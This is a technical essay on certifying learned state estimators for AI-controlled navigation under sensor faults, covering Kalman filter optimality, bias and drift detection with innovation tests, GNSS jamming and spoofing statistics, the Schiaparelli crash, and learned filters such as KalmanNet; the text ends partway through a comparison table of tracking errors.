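# Certifying learned state estimators for AI-controlled navigation under sensor faults

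## Learned state estimation and sensor faults: the background

State estimation is the task of working out where a vehicle is and how it is moving from sensor readings that are noisy, incomplete and sometimes wrong. The *state* is the set of quantities a controller needs to know about the vehicle, typically its position, velocity and attitude (the way it points and tilts). A *state estimator* is an algorithm that computes the state from sensor readings and, usually, a model of motion. Airliners, drones and self-driving cars all run at least one. Since the 1960s, most state estimators have been versions of the Kalman filter, which weighs a prediction against a measurement according to how uncertain each one is. In a *learned estimator*, at least one part is a model trained on data, nearly always a neural network. Such an estimator can be very accurate while its sensors work, but showing that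 it stays reliable when one of them fails is a separate and harder task.

### From the sensor to the control action

No single sensor measures the whole state. An ordinary satellite-navigation receiver gives position, speed and time, but not attitude. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure acceleration and rotation, which a computer can add up from a known starting position to track where the vehicle has gone. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What happens when an aircraft loses GPS?* describes how an airliner combines satellite navigation and these inertial measurements with signals from radio beacons on the ground, some of which give direction and others distance.

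The blending is necessary because inertial sensors drift. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the error in the computed position is half that figure times the square of the elapsed time, or 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 kilometres after ten. A satellite fix every second limits this error. Without the fixes, the error grows again from its last value.

Most estimators deal with this by predicting and correcting. From the last estimate and the last control command, the estimator predicts what each sensor ought to read next. The difference between the actual reading and the predicted one is the *innovation*, and the estimator uses it to correct the prediction. Many estimators also report a *covariance*, a matrix that states how large they expect their errors to be and how those errors go together. (A vehicle may be surer of its height than of its position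 along the track, for instance.)

The estimate then goes to the controller. An *AI controller* is a learned policy that chooses control actions from the estimated state, without access to the true state. The estimator and controller form a loop in which each action moves the vehicle, the sensors take new readings, and the estimator runs again. Suppose the estimator places a drone five metres left of its track when the drone is on the track. The controller steers it five metres to the right, which takes it off course while the estimate shows it on the track.

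### A vehicle on a line

A very small example can carry most of the ideas that follow. A vehicle moves along a straight line, so its state is a single number, the position x in metres. At each step k the controller issues a command u, and the vehicle moves by that amount plus a random disturbance w:

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + uₖ + wₖ, where w has variance 1 square metre.

A position sensor then gives a reading z, which is the true position plus noise v:

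zₖ = xₖ + vₖ, where v has variance 6 square metres.

Both random terms are normally distributed with mean zero, and all draws are independent. The estimator receives the commands, the readings and the two variances, but not x. The disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 metre per step and the sensor noise one of about 2.4 metres, so the motion is much less noisy than the sensor. If the last estimate was 30 metres and the command was 10, the estimator predicts 40. A reading of 43 gives an innovation of 3 metres, which is ordinary for a sensor this noisy.

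### How sensors fail

A *sensor fault* occurs when a sensor departs from its specified behaviour. In the example, the second equation describes that behaviour, and each kind of fault violates it in a different way.

| Fault | What reaches the estimator | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Nothing | No zₖ arrives |
| Bias | Readings off by a constant | zₖ = xₖ + vₖ + b |
| Drift | Readings off by a growing amount | zₖ = xₖ + vₖ + d·(k − k₀), from step k₀ on |
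| Frozen value | The same reading again and again | zₖ stays at its value from step k₀ |
| Increased noise | Readings right on average but more scattered | The variance of v rises, say from 6 to 24 |
| Spoofing | Readings that an outside transmitter determines | zₖ can be anything |

Dropout differs from the other five faults because the estimator can detect that a reading is missing. It can then continue by prediction alone while its reported uncertainty grows. The other faults produce a number in the right format at the right time, and nothing in the number itself shows that it is wrong. A one-metre bias is masked by the 2.4 metres of ordinary noise, and a frozen sensor on a parked vehicle gives a good reading until the vehicle moves.

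Satellite navigation suffers from both dropouts and false readings. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines jamming as intentional radio interference that prevents a receiver from locking onto satellite signals, and spoofing as the broadcast of counterfeit signals that cause it to compute a false position or time. Jamming mostly produces dropouts, which crews usually notice at once. Spoofing can go undetected for a while, so EASA rates it the greater safety risk. The effects it lists include turns that no pilot commanded and false terrain warnings, some of which have led to steep climbs not coordinated with air traffic control. In the uncommanded turns, a false sensor reading led to a control action without any learned component being involved.

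Spoofing can mislead a vehicle that nobody meant to attack. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, sorts spoofing into seven classes. *ICAO EUR/NAT Briefing on GNSS RFI* (Niknejad, 2026) describes these classes, which range from repeaters that rebroadcast genuine signals with a slight delay, through transmitters aimed at another target, to several coordinated transmitters aimed at one aircraft. The targeted classes make it harder to prove anything about an estimator, because engineers have no statistics for an adversary's choices. They can measure how often a gyroscope develops a bias and how large the bias tends to be, but an adversary can choose any error, including one that imitates a slow drift.

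The usual defence is to compare sources. Military & Aerospace Electronics notes that if the satellite position disagrees with the inertial position and the beacons, the disagreement serves as a warning. This works only while the sources are independent, and in a blended system they may not stay independent. If the estimator has been correcting the inertial position with false satellite fixes, that position can no longer be used to check those fixes.

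The fault can outlast the interference. Niknejad warns that a receiver can appear to have recovered while false satellite data and timestamps remain in its memory, and that position errors can return hours later. Only a full power cycle or a cold restart guarantees recovery. An estimator that resumes using a sensor as soon as its readings look normal would be exposed to these later errors.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

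The best long series on how often aircraft lose GPS signal comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data that aircraft record automatically, so the count does not depend on pilots filing reports. It gives 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. One flight can lose the signal several times, so these rates are not shares of flights. From August 2021 to December 2025, aircraft recorded about 1.5 million losses in about 30.7 million flights. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA also found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

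The series counts only lost signals, which are easy to notice. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for it. Incident reports do cover spoofing, and they show a steeper rise. Reported spoofing was 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reported jamming was 67% higher (IATA, 2026). The recorded rate of signal loss rose by about 43% over the same two years, so part of the growth in jamming reports may come from more flights and more willingness to report. The same factors could inflate the spoofing figure, but it could also be too low, because crews can't report false positions they never notice.

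EASA (2026) monitors jamming and spoofing from the ground, using the data that aircraft broadcast. Each aircraft grades the quality of its own position from 0 to 11, and EASA infers jamming where several aircraft in one area drop below 7 after good grades earlier in the flight. It infers spoofing where two successive positions imply a physically impossible speed. This test catches spoofing that makes an aircraft's position jump a long way in a second, but it would miss a false position that drifts gradually from the true one. EASA's list of 25 November 2026 names 43 flight information regions (the blocks into which states divide airspace) as affected in the previous seven days and 49 in the previous thirty.

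In the worst places, interference is close to routine. According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025), Sweden and five neighbouring states told ICAO that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights by 365 airlines between January and April 2025. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* (2025) puts the share for April alone at 27.4% of flights in the region. In Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, the founder of a company that tracks such incidents says that interference affects around 900 flights a day worldwide. The Finnish transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026.

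Most of these flights end uneventfully. On 9 November 2026, about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had trouble with GPS for some twenty minutes, and seven of them, bound for Schiphol, reported it to air traffic control. According to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026), all seven landed safely using alternative systems. But an airliner has an expensive inertial unit, beacon receivers, a controller on the radio and two pilots who can choose to disregard a display. A small drone under an AI controller may have only a cheap inertial sensor and one satellite receiver. The figures therefore show how common the fault is, but give little indication of how it would affect a vehicle with nobody on board to question its displayed position.

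Designers also cannot wait for the interference to go away. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), by EASA and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, assumes that it will persist for the foreseeable future and rules out a quick technical fix for every aircraft type.

Engineers want learned estimators partly because a network may be able to replace a failed sensor, for example by working out position from a camera and a stored map. Jammers do not affect cameras, but nobody has a simple formula for turning a million pixel values into a position above a runway, so engineers either design the image features to match by hand or train a network to find them. A classical filter also needs equations for how the vehicle moves, and these are poor for tyre slip on wet gravel or a drone in gusty wind. A network can learn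 some of the missing behaviour from recorded trips. However, recorded trips contain few sensor faults, and a network's behaviour outside its training data is hard to predict.

### What it means to certify an estimator

A function is certified when an authority, which in aviation might be EASA or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts evidence that it meets a stated requirement in stated conditions. Those conditions, including sensor faults, make up the *operational design domain*. For the vehicle on a line, a suitable claim could be, with illustrative numbers, that the estimated position stays within 30 metres of the true one during sensor dropouts of up to twenty steps, with a probability of failure of at most one in ten million per step. That claim does not cover a biased sensor. The estimator might handle one well, but the certificate would give no grounds for relying on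 it to do so.

A good benchmark result, which people often treat as conclusive, doesn't rule out rare but disastrous errors, because a benchmark measures average error on a fixed set of data. An estimator that is 1 metre off in 999 cases and 100 metres off in the thousandth has an average error of 1.1 metres. It would score better than an estimator that is always 1.2 metres off, even though the second is the better choice for an aircraft.

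Testing does look for the failures, but showing that they are rare enough would take too long. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Demonstrating the one in ten million above would take some 30 million steps without a failure, under the stated conditions and with the stated faults, and any change to the network would put the result in doubt.

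Verification checks a system against its specification by test, analysis or mathematical proof. A proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs no tester would have thought of, but it shows only that the system meets the specification. For example, a proof that the error stays below 30 metres for all readings within 10 metres of the truth does not cover a spoofed reading that is off by 200 metres. Certification also requires someone other than the developer to judge that the specification was right and that the evidence from verification is sufficient.

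Skyband Systems, an American company, makes a cockpit unit that detects GPS interference using a separate satellite network and inertial sensors. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Skyband begins production of M100 avionics system for GPS interference detection*, the company had flown 17 test flights and started production but still needed qualification testing and FAA approval. The unit gives pilots supplementary information and replaces none of the aircraft's navigation equipment, so approval for that use would not cover feeding its position data to an automatic controller.

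## What makes a classical filter optimal, and when a fault ends it

The Kalman filter is the usual benchmark for learned estimators because, under stated conditions, no other estimator has a smaller average error. Those conditions require the sensor to work as specified. When a fault violates them, the filter keeps using the same equations and can report the same uncertainty as before.

### Predicting and correcting

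*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced the filter, which carries an estimate x̂ and its covariance P from each step to the next. Five matrices describe the vehicle and the sensor. F maps the state from one step to the next, B maps the command to its effect on the state, H maps the state to what the sensor measures, and Q and R are the covariances of the disturbance and the sensor noise. For the vehicle on a line, F, B and H are all 1, Q is 1 and R is 6.

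The equations below follow *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026), with a term added for the command. A superscript minus sign marks a prediction that does not yet use the new reading. The last column shows the calculation for the step from the previous section.

| Quantity | Formula | On the line |
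|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | x̂⁻ₖ = F x̂ₖ₋₁ + B uₖ | 30 + 10 = 40 m |
| Prediction covariance | P⁻ₖ = F Pₖ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q | 2 + 1 = 3 m² |
| Innovation | νₖ = zₖ − H x̂⁻ₖ | 43 − 40 = 3 m |
| Innovation covariance | Sₖ = H P⁻ₖ Hᵀ + R | 3 + 6 = 9 m² |
| Gain | Kₖ = P⁻ₖ Hᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ | 3/9 = 1/3 |
| Corrected state | x̂ₖ = x̂⁻ₖ + Kₖ νₖ | 40 + 3/3 = 41 m |
| Corrected covariance | Pₖ = P⁻ₖ − Kₖ Sₖ Kₖᵀ | 3 − 1 = 2 m² |

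The gain sets how far the innovation moves the estimate. Here the prediction has half the variance of the sensor, so the estimate moves a third of the way towards the reading. The variance is 2 square metres both before and after the step, because the motion adds 1 and the reading removes 1. A filter that starts from a single fix with a variance of 6 approaches this value quickly, with its variance falling to 3.2, 2.5 and 2.2 over the next three steps.

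The formulas for the covariance and the gain do not use sensor readings, so an engineer could compute both for the whole trip before the vehicle moves, and no later reading would change them.

### The optimality theorem

With a gain of K, the corrected estimate has an error variance of 3(1 − K)² + 6K², which reaches its minimum of 2 at K = 1/3. Ignoring the reading (K = 0) gives a variance of 3, weighting it equally with the prediction (K = 1/2) gives 2.25, and using the reading alone (K = 1) gives 6.

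The full theorem covers every way of computing an estimate from the readings so far, including nonlinear ones. In *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) the proof goes through the conditional mean, which is the average of all the states the vehicle could be in, weighted by how probable the readings make them. Call it m, and let g be any other estimate from the same readings. Then

E|x − g|² = E|x − m|² + |m − g|²,

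where E is the expected value given the readings. The last term is never negative, so no g does better than m. If everything is linear and Gaussian, the Kalman filter computes exactly m.

The Kalman filter is optimal when the motion and measurement are linear and the filter's matrices are the true ones. The starting state, the disturbance and the sensor noise must also be Gaussian (normally distributed). The disturbance and noise must have mean zero and be independent of each other and from step to step. *Online Learning of Kalman Filtering* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such complete and exact knowledge of the system is generally absent in real applications.

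Among linear estimators, which compute a weighted sum of the readings, the Kalman filter minimises the mean squared error whether or not the noise is Gaussian. The calculation of the gain above used only variances and independence. *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (2024) argues that engineers often dismiss the filter for no good reason, because its optimality does not require a Gaussian assumption. But *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) points out that a nonlinear estimator may do better when the noise is not Gaussian, and *Observer-Side Parameter Estimation For Adaptive Control* (2017) warns that even the best linear estimator may be very bad.

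The gap can be large. Suppose the position sensor is exact in 98% of readings and off by 17.3 metres, in either direction, in the other 2%. The noise variance is still 6, so the Kalman filter keeps its gain of 1/3 and its error variance of 2. A cruder rule takes any reading within 8 metres of the prediction as its estimate and ignores the rest. Its mean squared error is about 0.02 square metres, a hundredth of the Kalman filter's. Many sensor faults also produce rare, large errors, so this case matters for certification.

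Under the separation principle, an engineer can design a controller as if it had the true state, design the filter separately, and connect the two without losing optimality. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, states that this holds for a linear system with Gaussian noise, no constraints and a quadratic cost. Nonlinear motion, constraints or a different cost can break the principle, so neither a small estimation error nor a Kalman filter is enough by itself to justify an AI controller treating the estimate as the true state.

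### Vehicles and sensors that are not linear

Most working filters are approximations, because vehicle turns and measurements of distance and angle involve nonlinear functions. The extended Kalman filter replaces each nonlinear function with its tangent at the current estimate and then uses the equations in the table. The unscented filter instead passes a small set of chosen points through the nonlinear functions and computes a mean and covariance from the results. A particle filter tracks a large number of weighted samples of the state and needs neither linearity nor Gaussian noise.

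The extended, unscented and particle filters all keep the cycle of prediction and correction, and all still need a model of the motion and the sensor. The theorem does not fully hold for any of them. The extended and unscented filters only approximate both the conditional mean and the covariance. A particle filter is guaranteed to approach the conditional mean as the number of samples grows without limit, but an onboard computer can use only a finite number.

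Suppose the sensor on the line instead measures the distance to a beacon 30 metres to the side of x = 0. The estimate is 0, uncertain by tens of metres, and the sensor reads 50. By Pythagoras, the vehicle is near +40 or −40. The slope of the distance is zero at x = 0, so the extended filter computes a gain of zero and leaves the estimate at 0. The points of an unscented filter lie symmetrically around 0, so its gain is also zero. A particle filter would keep two clusters of samples, one near each possible position. The average of the two clusters is still 0, so the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is a position where the vehicle almost certainly is not.

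### Three faults on the line

For the ordinary position sensor, the theorem holds exactly until a fault occurs. The control command enters both the real motion and the filter's prediction, so it cancels out of the estimation error. We can therefore work out how faults affect that error without knowing where the controller is steering.

The mildest fault is a dropout that the sensor reports. The filter skips the correction, and the variance grows by 1 per step, reaching 3 after one missed reading, 4 after two and 22 after twenty. The filter remains optimal because no estimator could do better without data. At a variance of 22, the standard deviation is 4.7 metres and the chance of an error beyond 30 metres is about 2 in ten billion. This is well below the one in ten million allowed by the illustrative claim in the previous section, so the claim still holds.

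The claim holds if the disturbance has the assumed variance of 1. But if gusty wind doubles the disturbance's standard deviation to 2 metres and nobody changes the filter, then after twenty missed readings the filter still reports a variance of 22 when the actual variance is 84. An error beyond 30 metres then has a chance of about one in 900, more than ten thousand times the limit in the claim. During the dropout, there are no readings to reveal the mismatch.

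For faults that nobody announces, the standard safeguard is the *innovation test*. It divides the squared innovation by the variance that the filter predicted for it, or in matrix form computes νᵀS⁻¹ν. If the model is right, this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the reading has components. An engineer picks a threshold for a tolerable rate of false alarms. On the line a threshold of 9 sounds the alarm when the innovation exceeds 9 metres, three standard deviations, and gives one false alarm in about 370 steps. (A related statistic uses the estimation error in place of the innovation, but it requires the true state and so serves only in testing.)

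If the sensor suddenly develops a constant bias of 6 metres and the filter keeps processing readings as usual, the first innovation averages 6 metres. The filter adds a third of it to the estimate. The next prediction is therefore 2 metres off in the direction of the bias, so the next innovation averages only 4 metres.

| Step after the bias begins | Mean innovation | Mean error of the estimate | Chance of an alarm |
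|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 m | 2.0 m | 15.9% |
| 2 | 4.0 m | 3.3 m | 4.8% |
| 3 | 2.7 m | 4.2 m | 1.7% |
| 4 | 1.8 m | 4.8 m | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1.2 m | 5.2 m | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.2 m | 5.9 m | 0.3% |

The mean innovation shrinks by a third at each step while the mean error climbs towards 6 metres. The fault becomes harder to detect because the filter's predictions move into line with the faulty sensor. The 9-metre alarm misses the bias at the first step about 84% of the time, and in about 78% of cases it does not trigger at any of the first five steps. The filter's reported standard deviation is 1.4 metres throughout. A controller that holds the estimate on target will leave the vehicle 6 metres from the target.

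Lowering the threshold to 6 metres would catch the first biased reading half the time, but it would also cause a false alarm about once in 22 steps. Waiting for more readings doesn't help much either, because the innovations shrink so fast that the total evidence in them is finite. Even an ideal test, given the exact size and starting time of the bias and every later reading, would detect the bias only about 46% of the time if its false-alarm chance were 0.27% for the whole run.

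A drift of 0.3 metres per step is worse. The mean innovation settles at 0.9 metres, because the filter moves its estimate by one third of the innovation and must move it 0.3 metres each step to follow the readings. The alarm then sounds about once in 250 steps instead of once in 370, which hardly anyone would notice. Meanwhile the mean error grows without limit and passes 30 metres after about a hundred steps.

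A monitor can detect a steady offset in the innovations by averaging them for long enough. Over a hundred steps the average has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, so an offset of 0.9 metres is three standard deviations from zero. By then the estimate is about 30 metres off. A drift of 0.1 metres per step takes about 900 steps to stand out as clearly, and by then the error is about 90 metres. The slower the drift, the larger the error when the test detects it, and an adversary who can spoof the sensor can choose a slow drift.

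The innovation test is much better at detecting abrupt faults. If the sensor freezes while the vehicle moves 10 metres per step, the alarm is nearly certain by the second step. If the noise variance rises from 6 to 24, each reading has about a 10% chance of triggering the alarm. But an alarm shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree. If the 6-metre bias goes unnoticed for a while and then vanishes, the first correct reading produces a mean innovation of −6 metres. A monitor that treats the alarm as a sensor fault would then reject the correct reading and keep the corrupted estimate.

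### When only some readings arrive

A Kalman filter remains optimal when it knows which readings were lost, but its error may still grow too large for the estimate to be useful. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues worked out how many readings a filter can lose before its error grows without bound. In their model, each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. They replaced each lost reading with a dummy one and let its noise variance go to infinity, which removes the correction, so the filter carries its prediction forward. They showed that this is still the estimator with the smallest error variance, given the readings that arrived and the record of which ones did.

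For systems in which errors grow by themselves, Sinopoli and colleagues proved that there is a critical arrival rate for sensor readings. The expected error covariance stays bounded above this rate, but at or below it grows without limit for at least some starting conditions. If the state is a single number and each step multiplies an error by a factor α with magnitude greater than 1, the critical rate is 1 − 1/α². For α = 1.25, the critical rate is 0.36, so more than 36% of the readings must arrive to keep the expected error covariance bounded. In a simulation of such a system, raising the arrival rate slightly, from just below the critical value to just above it, cut the error by a factor of about 1,000.

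The formula compares the probability of losing n readings in a row, (1 − λ)ⁿ, with the factor by which the error variance grows during that run, α²ⁿ. If the variance grows faster than the probability shrinks, a few very long runs dominate the average variance, which diverges.

The vehicle on a line carries its errors over unchanged, so α is 1 and any arrival rate above zero keeps the average bounded. Under the paper's upper bound, the expected prediction variance is at most 4.6 square metres if half the readings arrive and 14.2 if one in ten does, compared with 3 when they all do. The filter also does not need the arrival rate in advance. A fixed-gain estimator tuned to one loss rate performs considerably worse at another.

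The result has two gaps for certification. The first is that it assumes readings are lost independently at random, whereas jamming removes them in long blocks, as the slow receiver recoveries in IATA's sample illustrate. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in a later paper also titled *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, extended the analysis to losses that follow a Markov process, in which the chance of losing a reading depends on the current condition of the link, so losses can come in bursts. The second gap is that a bounded average gives little information about the worst runs. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, studied the probability that the error covariance stays below a given limit, which is closer to what a certifying authority would ask for. All of these analyses assume that the readings that arrive are uncorrupted.

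### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. No learned component was involved. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, describes a conventional estimator that calculated the lander's attitude by adding up rotation rates from an inertial measurement unit. It then calculated height by combining this attitude with the distance to the ground measured by radar.

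The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As it inflated, the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second, and its rotation rate exceeded what the inertial unit could measure. The unit raised a saturation flag, and while the flag was up, the software assumed a constant rotation at the maximum measurable rate, although the lander was swinging back and forth. The saturation lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement in The Planetary Society's *Schiaparelli investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE*. In that time the attitude estimate went wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were hanging almost upside down.

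The swinging soon died away and the descent looked normal. The radar came on nearly a minute after the parachute command and measured distances correctly. The software converted each distance to a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would become a height of −3.9 kilometres.

The software compared the radar with the inertial measurements, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. It then accepted the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that a mismatch would mean a radar problem and that the lander couldn't land without the radar. They had made no provision for a wrong attitude. The negative height met the condition for releasing the parachute. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell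 from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 540 kilometres per hour.

This failure shows the weakness of the innovation test. The check found the disagreement, but the software resolved it by keeping the wrong source. The cause may not have been a sensor fault in the strict sense, since the inquiry found no malfunction in the inertial unit. The project team believed the saturation flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured its duration when the unit was delivered. At the rate that built up 165 degrees of error in about a second, 15 milliseconds would have added about 2.5 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen judges that the landing would then probably have succeeded, and the design's other weaknesses would probably never have been discovered.

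The team had tested the descent in Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a run many times with randomly drawn conditions. Their parachute model left out how a canopy's open area pulses at supersonic speed, and the simulated rotation rates were too low. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory repeated the simulations with a more detailed model, a considerable number of runs exceeded the unit's limit. More runs of the original simulation would not have revealed the problem, because none would have included the dangerous motion.

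The inquiry's recommendations include simple checks, such as that a height cannot be negative and cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to below ground level in one second. These checks use physical limits instead of noise statistics, so they still apply when nobody modelled the cause of the error. They wouldn't catch the 6-metre bias on the line, where every estimate looks plausible.

### Adding the fault to the model

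One way to handle a fault is to include it in the model. Engineers often do this with inertial sensors by adding the bias of a gyroscope or accelerometer to the state, so that the filter estimates it along with the position. If the assumed statistics of the bias are right, the theorem applies to the enlarged problem and the covariance includes the uncertainty about the bias.

On the line, this has limited benefit because the position sensor measures the sum of position and bias. If both carry over from step to step, no number of readings can separate them. The filter's variance would be larger and more realistic, but its estimate could still be 6 metres off. Separating the two requires another source of position with different faults. Protection levels in aviation are based on comparisons between redundant sensors.

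A spoofed signal has no statistics that an engineer could add to the filter's model. The engineer can invent a distribution for the attacker's choices, and the filter will then be optimal on average over attacks drawn from that distribution, but the real attacker has no reason to follow it. Kalman optimality is always an average of this kind, taken over the disturbances, noise and faults in an assumed model. It does not bound the error in a single run, and it gives no guarantee for a fault outside the model.

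## What learned estimators replace and what can be proved about them

A classical filter needs a model of the motion, a model of the sensor and the size of the noise in each. A learned estimator gets at least one of these from data, or maps sensor readings directly to a state estimate without them. What an engineer can prove about it depends largely on which parts are learned, because the mathematics of the classical filter still applies to the rest.

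### Five places for a network

*AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, 2024) describes designs ranging from a Kalman filter with one small learned part to a network that does all the estimation. The table sorts such designs by which part is learned.

| Learned part | What stays classical | What the engineer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Noise covariances | Both models and the gain formula | Noise sizes fixed in advance |
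| Gain | Both models and the innovation | The covariance, and any limit on the gain |
| Prediction | The sensor model and the correction | Equations for the motion |
| Measurement | The whole filter behind the network | Known statistics for the measurement errors |
| Whole map from readings to state | Nothing | Models, innovation and covariance |

Learning the noise covariances changes the filter least. An engineer can fit Q and R to recorded trips, or let a network output values at each step, for example a larger R when a camera image is dark. The gain still comes from the usual formula, which in one dimension is P⁻/(P⁻ + R). This gain is between 0 and 1 for any positive R, so the corrected estimate lies between the prediction and the reading even if the network's R is badly wrong.

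A network that outputs the gain itself has no such limit, so it could output a gain of 1.5, which would move the estimate past the reading, or −0.2, which would move it the wrong way. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Estimation for Partial Differential Equations*, Mowlavi and Benosman (2023) replace the whole product of gain and innovation with a nonlinear function, which they train by trial and error to keep the estimation error small. In simulated fluid flows with very few sensors, their estimator beat a Kalman filter built on the same simplified model, because the function could compensate for errors in that model.

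Other designs learn the prediction step. In DANSE, which Shlezinger and colleagues describe, a network takes the past readings and outputs a mean and covariance for the next state, so the designer doesn't need a model of how the vehicle moves. The ordinary correction step then updates this prediction with the new reading, using a known sensor model and known sensor noise.

Engineers usually use a learned measurement when the raw data are images or long stretches of inertial readings. A virtual sensor computes a quantity that no sensor on board measures, such as a car's sideways speed from its wheel speeds and steering angle. Learned inertial odometry estimates distance travelled from about a second of accelerometer and gyroscope readings. Other networks find known points in a camera image, such as the corners of a runway. In each case, an ordinary filter treats the network's output as a sensor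 reading, with a noise covariance that the engineer estimates from recorded data.

The filter's theorem then requires the network's errors to be independent from step to step, and they often aren't. Suppose a network turns camera images into positions on the line with an error variance of 6, as the filter assumes, but successive images look so alike that successive errors have a correlation of 0.9. The filter still computes an error variance of 2, when the true variance is 5.6.

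A network that maps readings directly to the state can in principle approximate almost any function, including the best possible estimator. It needs no equations, so wrong equations cannot degrade its estimates. But Shlezinger and colleagues point out that it lacks the Kalman filter's theoretical guarantees, interpretable internal quantities and built-in measure of uncertainty. It also adapts poorly. If a new position sensor has half the noise variance, an engineer using a Kalman filter changes R from 6 to 3, and the gain settles at 0.43 instead of 0.33. A network that maps readings to the state would probably need retraining, as would a learned gain, even though the change is fully known.

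### KalmanNet

*KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most prominent filters with a learned gain. It assumes that the engineer has at least approximate models of the motion and the sensor but doesn't know the noise covariances. A Kalman filter uses those covariances only to compute the gain, so *KalmanNet* replaces that computation with a network and keeps the rest of the filter.

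1. The filter predicts the next state from the last estimate, and the next reading from the predicted state. It predicts no covariance.
2. It forms up to four differences: the new reading minus the one before, the innovation, the change in the estimate over the previous step, and the correction made in the previous step.
3. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, takes these differences and outputs the gain.
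4. The filter multiplies the innovation by this gain and adds the result to the prediction, as a Kalman filter does.

The network's memory consists of gated recurrent units. Each unit stores a list of numbers, and learned gates set how much of the list each new input overwrites. The more compact of two versions has three units, which stand in for the disturbance covariance Q, the prediction covariance P⁻ and the innovation covariance S. Each unit feeds its output to the next, and the last two together produce the gain. In one experiment, this version had about 25,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 500,000 for a version with a single larger memory.

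The labels Q, P⁻ and S describe what the designers intended the units to store. Training rewards only an accurate state estimate, so the stored numbers need not be covariances, and a later evaluation found they could not be used as such. Several KalmanNet variants add outputs for the covariance.

Training the network does not require knowing the right gain, because the error of the final estimate determines which way the gain should move. In the step on the line with a prediction of 40 metres and an innovation of 3 metres, a gain of 1/3 corrects the prediction by 1 metre. If the true position was 42 metres, the needed correction was 2 metres. The slope of the squared error with respect to the gain is then 2 × (1 − 2) × 3 = −6, so training raises the gain. Other steps lower it. Over many steps, these changes balance when the gain equals the average product of innovation and needed correction,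 divided by the average squared innovation. On the line, this is 3/9, the Kalman gain.

Unlike the Kalman filter's gain, KalmanNet's gain depends on the sensor readings, so a faulty reading affects both the innovation and the gain that multiplies it. This could help if the network has learned to lower the gain after an outlier. But a faulty reading could also raise the gain, and the filter's equations don't rule that out.

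Revach and colleagues report that KalmanNet comes close to the Kalman filter's error on linear problems and beats the extended, unscented and particle filters when the models are wrong or strongly nonlinear. The particle filter they tested used only 100 samples. An early version of KalmanNet estimated the speed of an autonomous racing car more accurately than a model-based filter did, and ran on the car's control unit.

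### A comparison on real traffic

Results on real road data have been less clear. In *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier finding that the original KalmanNet was less accurate and less stable than rule-based filters on automotive radar. Their new version, AM-KNet, has separate network modules for radar, lidar (a laser scanner) and camera. A second network adjusts the first based on the object's type, motion and position relative to the car.

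AM-KNet tracks other road users rather than the car itself, but the estimation problem has the same form. Mehrfard and colleagues compared it with an unscented Kalman filter built for driving and with OAFuser, a Kalman filter that re-estimates its noise covariances at every step, on two public collections of recorded traffic, nuScenes (Boston and Singapore, about 100,000 test steps) and View-of-Delft (the Netherlands, about 19,000).

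| Error | AM-KNet | Unscented filter | OAFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, forward position, mean | 2.13 m | 4.35 m | 6.38 m |
| nuScenes, forward position, median | 0.26 m | 0.26 m | 0.38 m |
| nuScenes, sideways position, mean | 0.73 m | 1.95 m | 3.25 m |
| View-of-Delft, forward position, mean | 0.27 m | 0.74 m | 1.20 m |
| View-of-Delft, sideways speed, mean | 0.57 m/s | 0.34 m/s | 1.20 m/s |

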